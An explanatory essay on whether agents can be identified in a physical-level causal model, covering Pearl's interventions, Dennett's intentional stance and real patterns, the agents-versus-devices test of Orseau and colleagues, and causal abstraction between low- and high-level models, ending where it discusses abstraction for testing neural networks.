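# Whether agents can be identified in a physical causal model, or only in a higher-level model that already contains them

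## The question, and the causal models in which it is asked

A causal model is a set of variables and rules for how each variable depends on others. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists use such models to work out what would happen if someone made a change, such as giving a drug, raising a price or shutting a valve. An agent is something that acts for reasons, such as a person, an animal, a firm or perhaps a computer program. A causal model of the physical world has variables for particles or for the contents of small regions of space. None of these variables is an agent. Can we identify agents by studying such a model, or do they appear only in models whose makers already included them?

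The question is part of a larger philosophical one about how physics relates to the sciences of mind and behaviour. It also has practical importance in AI safety research, where analysts draw a causal diagram of a system and use it to infer what the system has an incentive to do. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that modellers often just assume the diagram, and that a mistake in it can cause a mistake in the safety analysis.

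### Variables, arrows and interventions

A standard teaching example, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (2014), has five variables: the season, whether it rains, whether a sprinkler is on, whether the pavement is wet, and whether it is slippery. The model's diagram, called its causal graph, shows each variable as a node and each direct influence as an arrow. Arrows run from season to rain and sprinkler, from rain and sprinkler to wet pavement, and from wet pavement to slipperiness. No arrow runs from season to slipperiness, because the season makes the pavement slippery only by making it wet.

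Each node has an equation. The sprinkler's equation gives its state as a function of the season and of any other influences that have no node of their own. Pearl treats each equation as a separate mechanism, which one can override without disturbing the rest. An intervention overrides a mechanism by setting its variable from outside. Pearl writes do(sprinkler = on) for turning the sprinkler on by hand. To work out the effect, one replaces the sprinkler's equation with "sprinkler = on" and deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler. The remaining equations then determine everything downstream.

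Setting a variable differs from observing it. Suppose the dry and wet seasons are equally long, and rain falls on 10% of dry-season days and 60% of wet-season days. The sprinkler runs on 80% of dry-season days and 20% of wet-season days. Somebody who sees the sprinkler running should conclude that the season is dry with probability 0.8, and so should put the chance of rain at 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. Somebody who turns the sprinkler on themselves learns nothing about the season, so they should leave the chance of rain at its overall average of 35%.

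The word "intervention" suggests a person who intervenes. If causal models relied on that idea, they would contain agents from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes one such view, proposed by Peter Menzies and Huw Price in 1993, on which one event causes another when bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. The definition of intervention now in general use doesn't require an agent. It counts any process with the right causal history, meaning roughly that the process takes over control of the variable and influences the supposed effect only through that variable. A wiring fault that switches on the sprinkler in any season would qualify. Interventions therefore don't presuppose agents, and if a causal model contains agents implicitly, they must come from its variables.

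### One garden, drawn twice

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues explain agency with the example of Mr Jones, who can turn on his sprinkler or leave it off. In their diagram, one node represents his decision, with the values "watering" and "not watering", and an arrow runs from it to a node for how green the grass is. Jones waters the grass because watering makes it green, and he probably would not water it if it needed no water.

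We can also model the same morning without a variable for Jones. Suppose we divide a garden ten metres square, and the air above it to a height of three metres, into 300,000 cubes, each ten centimetres on a side. Each cube has a variable for its contents at each instant (air, water, soil, brass, skin), and the instants are so close together that nothing crosses more than one cube between them. Arrows run from each cube and its neighbours at one instant to that cube at the next. This is a physical-level graph, a causal graph whose nodes are small physical quantities. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* describes a similar graph, with variables for the physical properties of small regions of space-time. Interventions still make sense in such a graph, since we can replace the air in a cube with water and work out what follows.

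The second drawing has no node for Jones or for his decision. At eight o'clock he occupies about a hundred cubes by the kitchen door. A minute later he occupies a different hundred by the tap, unless the sky looked dark and he stayed where he was. "Jones turns on the sprinkler" is a pattern across thousands of variables in which, roughly, a hand-shaped arrangement of skin and bone closes on the brass tap and the tap rotates. The cubes in which this happens depend on where he walked.

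Getting from the second drawing to the first requires a coarse-graining, a mapping that groups many low-level states or variables into fewer high-level ones. It might map every arrangement of the 300,000 cubes to either "water on" or "water off". A model whose variables come from such a mapping is a higher-level model. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that defining the objects in a causal model can amount to coarse-graining. Some coarse-grainings are bad. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses total cholesterol, which combines two kinds of cholesterol with different effects on the heart. "Raise total cholesterol by ten points" therefore does not specify a definite experiment, because the result depends on which kind went up.

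Kenton and colleagues say that the variables of a model should be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. This means we can't add a node for Jones's decision to the model of the cubes. The value "watering" would rule out every arrangement of cubes in which nobody touches the tap, so nobody could set the node while holding the cubes fixed. The two drawings have to remain separate models, with a mapping between them.

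The garden also has an outside, so somebody can reach in and change a cube. A physical-level graph of the whole universe leaves nothing outside it to intervene, and Pearl has written that in such a model "causality disappears because interventions disappear". The remark is controversial, according to the encyclopedia's entry on manipulability. One critic answers that a physicist can still imagine the universe in a different state and use the laws of physics to compute what would happen next.

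### What identifying an agent can mean

"Identifying an agent" can refer to several tasks. One is to establish that the garden contains an agent and not just a timer on the tap. Another is to find where the agent ends, whether at Jones's skin or at the gardening glove. A third is to determine which events are his choices (opening the tap, presumably, but not sneezing), and a fourth is to determine what he is trying to achieve by them.

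Someone can do one of these jobs without being able to do the others. A neighbour who finds the sprinkler running on dry mornings and off on wet ones has some reason to suspect an agent, without knowing who it is or where it ends. Somebody else might know Jones's exact outline but not whether he opened the tap on purpose or stumbled against it. A third person may know that he opened it on purpose but not whether he wanted to water the grass or spray the cats.

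Formal work tends to address one or two of the jobs at a time. Kenton and colleagues mostly address choices and aims. They produce a game graph, which is a causal graph with decision nodes for an agent's choices, utility nodes for what the choices aim at, and chance nodes for the rest. They find these labels by experiment, based on the idea that an agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Work on Markov blankets addresses the agent's boundary. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside.

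*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel and colleagues, 2025) lists what a person must settle before judging that something is an agent, starting with a boundary between what is internal to it and what is external. On this account, somebody asking where Jones ends must supply in advance the boundary they are trying to find.

### The circularity objection

The general objection grows out of an argument in Abram Demski's essay *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*. Demski credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat. The numbered premises below set it out.

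1. A physical-level graph has no agent nodes.
2. An agent, or an agent's choice, is therefore at best some function of many nodes.
3. Infinitely many such functions exist, and the graph marks none of them as special.
4. The modeller selects the right function by already seeing the agent.

So a method of this kind can identify only agents that the modeller has already recognised. As Demski puts it, one can draw the agent-level model only "if you already understand your agent as a coherent object". Demski's own objection is narrower than this general one, because it concerns only the use of Markov blankets to define an agent's boundary. Demski allows that some other mathematical account might work, and later qualified even the claim about Markov blankets.

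The opening premise is true by construction, and Jones's walk to the tap illustrates the next one. "Infinitely many" is correct for continuous quantities, but a finite graph whose nodes have finitely many values has only finitely many functions. There are still too many to enumerate in practice. Ten yes-or-no nodes already allow 2^1024 yes-or-no functions, a number with 309 digits. Nearly all of these functions are junk, such as "cube 17 holds water and cube 90,112 held air four seconds ago".

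Philosophers disagree about whether anything short of recognising the agent can sort the junk from the rest, and their dispute is older than the argument about agents. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that the interventionist account of causal explanation lacks effective constraints on which variables to use. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, assumes that some choices are better than others for causal analysis, and defends criteria for telling which. Neither paper is about agents in particular. But if there are good criteria that never mention agents, they could mark some functions as special, and it would matter much less that the graph does not.

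The argument depends mostly on the claim that the modeller selects the function by already seeing the agent. Part of this claim is uncontroversial, since somebody or something has to supply the variables. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) observes that structural causal models take their variables as given, while observations of the real world usually do not arrive divided into such units. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their own algorithms work out the structure among a given set of variables and do not choose the set. But the claim goes further and holds that the only way to supply the variables is to recognise the agent first. Researchers in causal representation learning are trying to get machines to learn high-level variables from raw data, and a machine that did so without any hint about agents would be a counterexample.

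### Three conclusions that differ in strength

The weakest conclusion is that the cubes and arrows of the physical level are not enough by themselves to identify which patterns are agents. The graph does contain the information, because every function of the cubes, including the one for Jones's decision, can be computed from them. But it provides no reason to compute that function rather than another.

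A stronger conclusion is that finding agents requires a higher-level model. This rules out any test that works directly on the cubes, such as one that searches them for a statistical signature of agency without forming intermediate variables. It leaves open where the higher-level variables come from and whether any of them has to be an agent.

The strongest conclusion is that agents must be primitive nodes of the higher-level model, meaning nodes that are not built from other nodes. Demski describes such a model, in which a single node represents the agent at each moment, wherever the agent is.

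Temperature shows how one can accept the need for a higher-level model without assuming that it already contains agents. No molecule has a temperature, and nothing in a list of positions and velocities indicates that the average kinetic energy is worth calculating. A physicist who wants to talk about heat therefore needs a higher-level variable, but can construct it from the molecules rather than take it as given. A higher-level model of the garden could similarly have nodes for the position of the tap, the flow of water, the colour of the grass and the look of the sky, with no node called "Jones" or "decision". Whether the position of the tap is somebody's choice would then be an open question about that model. An opponent will reply that nobody would have thought of those four variables without having Jones in mind.

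### When dependence is circular

A procedure is viciously circular when it needs its own output as input. The manipulability theory of causation faces a similar charge, because it explains causation through interventions, which are themselves causal. The encyclopedia's entry on manipulability gives the defence that the theory presupposes other causal facts, not the one in question. An experimenter who turns the tap to test whether the sprinkler wets the grass has to know that turning it does not wet the grass by some other route, and that whatever made them turn it is not also wetting the grass. They do not have to know beforehand whether the sprinkler wets the grass.

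The same standard applies to agents. Suppose a modeller wants to learn whether an agent controls the tap. Knowing which cubes are tap, how to tell whether water is flowing and how to change the grass requires some knowledge of plumbing and botany. Relying on that knowledge is not viciously circular, but it would be viciously circular to rely on a variable "tap turned" that made sense only to someone who already regarded Jones as the person turning it.

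*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a related problem. It holds that an infinite regress follows if an external agent has to draw the line between a system and its environment, presumably because another agent must then draw the line around that one. A system that set its own boundary would avoid the regress.

Mere dependence on a modelling choice is a much milder problem, and it is common in causal modelling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that one variable is a direct cause of another only relative to a set of variables. In Pearl's graph, rain is an indirect cause of slipperiness because it acts through "wet pavement", but it becomes a direct cause if that variable is removed. Nobody infers from this that one must know the causes of slipperiness before looking for them. MacDermott and colleagues similarly treat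 agency as relative to a model. If the sprinkler broke, Jones would have no agency in the model of sprinkler and grass, though he could still walk about his garden.

A modeller may also start from a guess and test it. Jones looks like a person, so the modeller marks the tap as his decision and the green grass as his aim, then replaces the lawn with a kind of grass that needs no water and gives him time to notice. If the sprinkler still runs at seven every morning, the guess was wrong, and perhaps there is a timer. Kenton and colleagues offer their method partly as a way to check whether a proposed game graph is accurate. The modeller still assumes an agent at the start, but the result can contradict that assumption, which is impossible when a procedure simply returns its input. However, somebody has to make the guess first, so an agent that nobody thought to propose would never be tested.

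## 1971 to 2018: agents as patterns seen from a higher level of description

If an agent is a pattern in physical events, it could exist before anybody notices it, and the circularity objection would be weaker. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed such a view between 1971 and 1991. He started from the practical question of how people predict what a thing will do next.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

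In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considers a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could adopt the physical stance and calculate the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but the calculation is far too long for anyone to do. The player could instead adopt the design stance, reading the program and assuming that every part works as designed. By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way. The player can still adopt the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer knows where the pieces are and wants to win, and then working out the most rational move.

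Prediction gets easier but less reliable with each step from the physical stance to the design stance to the intentional stance. A design-stance prediction fails if flood water has got into the machine, and an intentional-stance prediction also fails if the program has a blind spot. In Mr Jones's garden, the physical stance would require following 300,000 cubes from instant to instant, while the intentional stance requires only assuming that he can see the grass is dry and wants it green.

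In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the method as deciding to treat an object as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Someone must already have picked out the object, because the method includes no way to choose between Jones, Jones and his watering can, or part of Jones and part of a hedge. In Dennett's 1971 example, explorers on a distant planet likewise find "things moving about its surface" before asking what those things want.

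The recipe is also circular, because we infer what a creature wants from what it does and believes, and what it believes from what it does and wants. Dennett accepts this, and argues that the interpretation is constrained by the creature's needs for survival, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. The circularity is harmless because the interpretation yields predictions that can turn out false. A mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another should go for the cheese, and if mice regularly went to the cat, we would have to reconsider what they want.

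A successful prediction does not always show that something is an agent, though. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The intentional stance correctly predicts that it will not move. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew what it would do and chose the belief and desire to fit, so the stance gave us no new predictive power. But this test depends on the observer, because one who could already predict everything would gain nothing from the stance, even when applying it to people.

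### Observers who can predict every particle

The philosopher Robert Nozick turned this into an objection. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every human movement from particles alone. They would see us as engineers see thermostats, and would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us. Whether we have beliefs would then seem to depend on how well the observer can predict us using physics.

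Dennett replies with the case of a stockbroker who orders 500 General Motors shares by telephone. The Martians predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers and vibrations of the vocal cords. But the fingers could have moved differently, or somebody else could have placed the order, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Martians who don't notice this have missed something real. In another of his examples, an Earthling overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone to somebody who is coming home within the hour with the boss and will pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. This looks like magic to a Martian, who can make the same prediction only by calculating such things as the braking at a junction five miles away that prevents a collision.

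Dennett admits a flaw in the story. A Martian who competes with an Earthling at making predictions already treats the Earthling as someone with beliefs and a desire to win. He concludes that the Martians might not apply such concepts to us, but must have them, since they must apply them to themselves.

The Martians have all the physical information, so the example does not show that agency is something over and above the physical facts. They lack a way to group physical states. Countless arrangements of particles count as ordering 500 shares, and the market responds to them all alike, so stating the regularity requires a coarse-grained variable such as "order placed". The example therefore supports the claim that some higher level is needed, but not the claim that agents must be primitive nodes, because "order placed" is still a function of the particles.

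The Martians might discover the variable without knowing what a broker is. They could substitute other finger movements in their physical model and compute that many of them lead to the same market outcome. But they would still need some reason to watch the market rather than, say, the temperature of the room.

### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data that is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A bit map records the data element by element. Dennett's example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form vertical bars. The bit map of this picture takes 900 bits. A shorter message would describe the bars and then list any dots that don't fit them. Dennett's test corresponds to Gregory Chaitin's definition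 of randomness, which counts a series as random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself.

Noise weakens a pattern gradually. If nine of the 900 dots are wrong, the list of exceptions takes about 90 bits, at ten bits for each dot's address. If a random quarter of the dots are wrong, such a list would be longer than the bit map, but an ideal code could still describe the picture in about 730 bits. If each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, no code is shorter than the bit map on average, and the pattern of bars is no longer present, even though the printer started with it.

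The pattern exists whether or not anybody can see it. If someone converted the dots into a string of hexadecimal (base 16) digits, most of us would see only gibberish, but the short description would still exist.

### Gliders

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid devised by the mathematician John Conway in which each square cell is on or off and has eight neighbours. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on comes on or stays on, a cell with exactly two keeps its state, and every other cell goes off. The rule applies only to cells, which never move, but an arrangement of five "on" cells called a glider reappears every four ticks one cell further along a diagonal. Other arrangements, called eaters, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then return to their original shape. Unlike the rule for cells, statements about gliders and eaters have exceptions, because stray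 debris can break up these patterns.

Runestone Academy's textbook chapter *Realism* questions whether a glider is a thing at all, since it isn't made of the same cells from one moment to the next. The chapter points out that the material in hurricanes and people also changes.

Suppose a glider moves across an otherwise empty grid of 100 by 100 cells for 40 ticks. Listing every cell at every tick takes 400,000 bits. Listing the five cells that are on at the start takes 70 bits, at 14 bits per address, and the rule generates the rest. Describing the start as a glider takes 18 bits, 14 for its position and 4 for its direction and current shape, plus a one-time definition of "glider". So nearly all the compression comes from the physics of the grid.

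The bigger saving is in computation. Applying the rule to every cell for 40 ticks takes 400,000 steps, but anyone who knows about gliders can get the same result by moving this one ten cells down and ten across.

Higher-level descriptions save far more work when the patterns are larger. Mathematicians have proved that a Life grid can contain a universal computer, and a universal computer can play chess. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10 trillion cells. A screen showing it at one millimetre per cell would be three kilometres across, and the pattern would look like a hazy glow from far enough away to see the whole. Someone who treated the pattern as a chess player could predict its next move by working out the best one, without calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

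### Does compression find the pattern or confirm it?

Dennett's definition gives a test for whether a pattern exists, but no method for finding one. He concedes that someone who had no idea a chess machine was possible would learn almost nothing from looking at its cells. The patterns are there, he writes, if we are "lucky or clever enough to hit on the right perspective". In this example, then, an observer first hypothesizes that there is a chess player and then uses compression to confirm it, which largely supports the circularity objection.

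A program could, however, find the glider without anybody having seen one. A three-by-three square of cells has only 512 possible arrangements, so the program could run each of them on an empty grid for four ticks and report any that reappeared somewhere else. Its programmer would have to assume that interesting objects are small and regain their shape as they move, but would not have to assume anything specific to gliders or agents. The same search could not find the chess player, because its 10 trillion cells have too many possible arrangements to list. Finding moving objects is also not enough to find agents, because a glider moves but has no goal.

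Gładziejewski (2025) explains in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* that no general method can compute the length of the shortest program that generates a series, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Practical methods therefore compare candidate rules, adding the length of each rule to the number of corrections it needs. Gładziejewski illustrates this with the series 0110111001101110. Repeating "01" takes 2 bits plus 10 corrections, repeating "01101111" takes 8 bits plus 2 corrections, and copying out the whole series takes 16 bits. The method picks "01101111", which has the lowest total, 10. But the series is actually "01101110" written twice, a rule that uses 8 bits and needs no corrections but was not among the candidates. A program that tried all 256 blocks of eight digits would have found it, so the error came from the choice of candidates rather than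 from using compression.

Gładziejewski also suggests that human brains learn ordinary concepts in roughly this way, by extracting patterns from sensory data. If so, our ability to recognise agents may have come from a search that did not begin with agents, though evolution could have supplied some of the candidate patterns.

Reading a grid as a game of chess also requires somebody to decide which stream of gliders stands for which move. With a contrived enough code, one could read a chess game into almost anything. In work summarised by the Santa Fe Institute, the philosopher Tyler Millhouse makes the related argument that compressibility isn't enough, because scientists often have to interpret their data first.

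A natural repair is to count the code as part of the description. Dennett argues similarly against "compressing" a picture by giving it a name, such as "F". A system with a name for every possible 900-dot picture would need names up to 900 bits long. Likewise, a code with the list of chess moves built into it would not shorten the total description.

### Does usefulness make agency subjective?

In 1971 Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. By 1981 he wanted to discourage the conclusion that belief is therefore subjective. He argued that anyone may adopt the intentional stance towards anything, but how well it works is an objective fact.

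Observers still have some choice of pattern. One may use a simple pattern and accept many errors, while another uses a complicated pattern with fewer errors, and both may get rich by betting on their predictions. Dennett also imagines two people interpreting the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. Their interpretations mostly agree, but one person predicts that she will order the steak and the other the lobster. Dennett holds that if both do equally well in the long run, no deeper fact determines which of them has described her real beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared such rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett thinks this understates how much they differ, since the two temperature scales never lead to different predictions.

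Other philosophers thought Dennett had made beliefs either too real or not real enough. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures corresponding to them, rather like sentences in a language of thought. Dennett replied that the intentional stance plainly works, and that this leaves open what in the brain makes it work. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a better pattern and make talk of beliefs obsolete. Dennett answered that a more accurate pattern might be too laborious to use. Richard Rorty, as Dennett reads him, held that the pattern exists only for the people who see it. Dennett objected that astrologers also see patterns in events, but those patterns don't help anyone win bets.

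Dennett's statements about whether beliefs are real are sometimes hard to reconcile. In 1981 he claimed that belief is perfectly objective. But the last chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), quoted in Fodor and Lepore's *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, sketches an emerging consensus that "strictly speaking" there are no beliefs or desires, although we can't do without talking about them. In 1991 he defended what he called a mild realism, and left it to others to decide whether that was really a form of realism.

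McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that compression cannot separate real patterns from spurious ones. Any data can be written as any chosen pattern plus a remainder. Oceanographers, for example, find several patterns in the same measurements of sea level, including a bulge at the equator caused by the Earth's rotation and broad hills and valleys caused by uneven gravity. If a real cause produces one pattern in some data and a second pattern is spurious, changing the other causes at work could alter the remainder until the spurious pattern gave the shorter description. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

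If that were right, compression could not answer the claim that nothing in a physical-level graph marks any function of its nodes as special. But Dennett defined a pattern as something that exists in some data, not as the trace of a hidden cause, so it's no surprise that different data contain different patterns. The remainder also counts towards the length of the description. Most patterns chosen at random leave a remainder that takes as much space to record as the original data, so they don't compress it. McAllister's argument does show that a pattern that compresses one set of observations may fail to compress another. A compression-based test for agents therefore depends on which behaviour somebody recorded.

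### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the choice between stances into a calculation, though they left out the design stance. They describe a device by a rule that gives its output for each history of inputs and outputs, and an agent by a goal. They assume that the agent chooses the outputs that best serve its goal, apart from occasional errors.

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as an agent, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent. It only reacted to the board, but describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, while describing it as an agent only requires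 saying that its goal was to win at Go.

Let D be the probability that devices, averaged over many possible rules, give to the observed outputs, given the inputs. Let G be the corresponding probability for agents, averaged over many possible goals. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

The researchers tested this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle responds only to what is in the cell in front of it and to its own last move. That gives 24 possible situations, and a fixed rule picks one of four moves for each, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules. In each situation, the calculation first gives every move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle keeps making the same move there, the probability of that move rises to 2/5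 the second time and 3/6 the third.

To describe the triangle as an agent, the researchers assumed that it wants to reach one of the balloons. They worked out the best move from every cell for each balloon, then averaged the probability of the triangle's moves over all possible error rates. If the triangle makes the single best move toward a balloon 20 times in a row, those moves have a probability of 1/21 under that goal.

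The table gives the results as negative natural logarithms of D and G. A lower number means a better explanation, and each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
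| Changed course between balloons, if agents must keep one goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| Changed course between balloons, if agents may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

For the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The triangle that took nearly twice as long as necessary to reach the blue balloon also counted as an agent, because that balloon was so hard to reach that a triangle was unlikely to wander there by chance.

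Whether something is judged to be an agent can depend heavily on which kinds of agent the observer considers possible. When the triangle changed course between balloons, the odds favoured a device by about a trillion to one if agents had to keep a single goal. Once the researchers allowed agents to switch goals, the same movements favoured an agent by about 700 trillion to one.

The formula also has no option for cases where neither explanation fits. It gave the random triangle a 0.92 probability of being a device, even though guessing each of the triangle's moves at random would score 138.6, better than either explanation.

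Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge. Computing power also matters. If every possible program counts as a device and computing time isn't penalised, some devices consist of a goal and a general procedure for pursuing goals. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that procedure to the description, however long the behaviour continues, so the advantage of the agent explanation is limited. This is close to the position of Nozick's Martians. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for computing time, which weakens the result, but then goals need a penalty too, or everything may look like an agent.

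### What the test takes for granted

Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" that receives inputs and returns outputs at regular steps. In their experiments, they choose the triangle as the system, its moves as the outputs, and the four balloons as its possible goals before applying the formula. The formula compares explanations of the triangle's moves, but it can't show whether the triangle was the right system to study.

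In Jones's garden, the test could help decide whether an agent or a timer controls the tap, and which of several listed aims the agent has. It could not find Jones among the 300,000 cubes, or determine that his outputs include opening the tap but not the warmth of his skin. There are far too many possible choices of system, inputs and outputs to run the test on each one and keep the best result. The results would also be hard to compare, since the behaviour to be explained differs with each choice.

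Kenton and colleagues instead criticise the test because there is little to compress in a small setting. If Jones chooses once whether to water, one bit records his choice, and mentioning his goal cannot shorten the record. Yet the causal models that analysts draw are usually this small, with one or two decisions.

Their other criticism is that the test considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfect for reducing the flow of water, so the test may classify it as an agent. One could answer, as Dennett did about the lectern, that we already know rocks stay where they are, and the goal adds nothing to that. This answer works for a rock but is weaker for an object that behaves in a complicated way and happens to serve some goal throughout, because the goal would shorten the description of its behavior.

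Dennett's own account also allows for evidence from changing something and seeing what happens, rather than from compressing a record of behaviour. He mentions a restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch", which would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. He notes that changing what people can read on the sign would matter more than changing the colour of its lettering. Similarly, if the pipe were wider, a plumber who wanted to stop the water would fetch a bigger plug, but the rock would stay the same size. Kenton and colleagues based their causal definition of agents on this difference.

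## 2013 to 2022: deriving the higher-level model from the physical one

Orseau and colleagues had to choose the triangle before they could compare explanations of its moves. Between 2013 and 2022, other researchers looked for rules for deriving a higher-level model from a physical one. If such a rule worked without mentioning agents, researchers could use it to find Jones without first recognising him as an agent.

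### When two causal models agree

Total cholesterol is a bad variable because it groups together states that have different effects. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give a general condition that rules out such mistakes. A low-level model and a higher-level model are consistent if two ways of predicting the effect of an intervention always give the same answer. The first is to compute the outcome in the low-level model and then translate it into higher-level terms. The second is to translate the intervention first and then compute its outcome in the higher-level model.

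To state this formally, let τ be a function that assigns a higher-level state to each low-level state, and let ω be a function that assigns a higher-level intervention to each allowed low-level intervention. The condition is

τ(P_low[do(i)]) = P_high[do(ω(i))] for every allowed intervention i.

P_low[do(i)] is the probability distribution over low-level states after intervention i. Applying τ to it gives the probabilities of the corresponding higher-level states. Every higher-level intervention must correspond to at least one low-level intervention. If adding to one low-level intervention produces another, the same must hold for their higher-level counterparts. Without this requirement, leaving the physical system alone could count as an intervention in the higher-level model.

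Averaging can produce a mapping that passes. Suppose Jones has two hoses and two flower beds. Hose 1 delivers 70% of its water to bed 1 and 20% to bed 2, while hose 2 delivers 30% to bed 1 and 60% to bed 2. The rest soaks into the path. The higher-level model has two variables, the average water per hose and the average water per bed, and it sets the bed average at 0.9 times the hose average. If the hoses release 10 and 0 litres, the beds receive 7 and 2. If the hoses release 4 and 6 litres, the beds receive 4.6 and 4.4. In both cases the hose average is 5 and the bed average is 4.5, as the higher-level model predicts. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averaging works in any linear model in which each source adds the same total per unit.

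Now suppose that hose 2 splits, so that only 20% of its water reaches bed 2. Releasing 10 and 0 litres still gives a bed average of 4.5, but releasing 4 and 6 litres now gives 3.3. The hose average is 5 in both cases, so no rule based only on that average can predict both results, and the mapping fails.

Even when both hoses work properly, the mapping passes only if people always set them together. If someone sets hose 1 to 10 litres and lets hose 2 vary, the hose average also varies, so no setting of the average describes what they did.

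### Which interventions count

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that the condition is too easy to satisfy when the modeller allows few interventions. In the extreme case, if two unrelated models each allow only one situation and no interventions, each counts as a higher-level version of the other.

Under their stricter definition, τ determines ω. Setting low-level variables counts as setting a higher-level variable to a value only if τ maps the low-level states that remain possible to exactly the higher-level states with that value. Every higher-level state must also correspond to some low-level state, so the higher-level model can't contain possibilities that the low-level one lacks.

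The modeller still has to choose which interventions to allow. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the higher-level model replaces an object's mass, velocity and height with its kinetic and potential energy. Raising the mass from 1 to 2 kilograms, at the same velocity and height, doubles both energies. But a mass of 2 kilograms is compatible with any combination of energies, because velocity and height could take any value. The stricter definition therefore treats changing the mass as doing nothing in the higher-level model, which wrongly predicts that the energies stay the same. The mapping meets the definition if the only interventions allowed set mass, velocity and height together.

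Beckers and Halpern describe the allowed interventions as those "that we care about for some reason or other", so the modeller's interests affect which higher-level models qualify. This differs from the circularity objection because someone can care about changing an object's mass without having any agent in mind.

### Why Jones is harder to model than his tap

Beckers and Halpern expect a kind of mapping they call constructive abstraction to be the most useful in practice. The modeller sorts the low-level variables into separate clusters, computes each higher-level variable from one cluster, and ignores any variables left over. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes this as perhaps the paradigmatic form of causal abstraction.

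Giving each higher-level variable a fixed set of cubes works for the tap, which stays in the same cubes all morning. A modeller can assign those cubes to a variable "tap position" and other cubes to "colour of the grass". This doesn't work for Jones's hand, because a variable for the hand would need different cubes as he walks.

John Wentworth raises this difficulty in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*. Beckers and Halpern had conjectured that, apart from a few technical exceptions, every mapping that supports all higher-level interventions is constructive. Wentworth doubted this because the values of some variables can determine which other variables interact. He first proposed a fluid of colliding particles as a counterexample, but later concluded that it didn't work. He replaced it with a model that shuffles a list of variables and treats the order of the shuffle as another variable.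 Recovering each item in the original list requires the shuffle order, so the items can't be computed from separate clusters of variables. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) also gives counterexamples to the conjecture.

So a legitimate higher-level variable does not have to correspond to a fixed region of space. It could follow Jones, and researchers studying moving objects later took up the problem of how a variable can do that. Allowing variables without a fixed location also greatly enlarges the set of mappings to search.

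### Too many mappings pass

Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no criterion for choosing among the mappings that satisfy their condition. Even a useless higher-level model can satisfy it and so be consistent with the physical model. Suppose the higher-level model's only variable is "cube 17 holds water and cube 90,112 held air four seconds ago". If the only allowed interventions set both of those cubes, the model predicts their effect on that variable perfectly.

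Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. They run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the mapping between them may be arbitrarily complicated.

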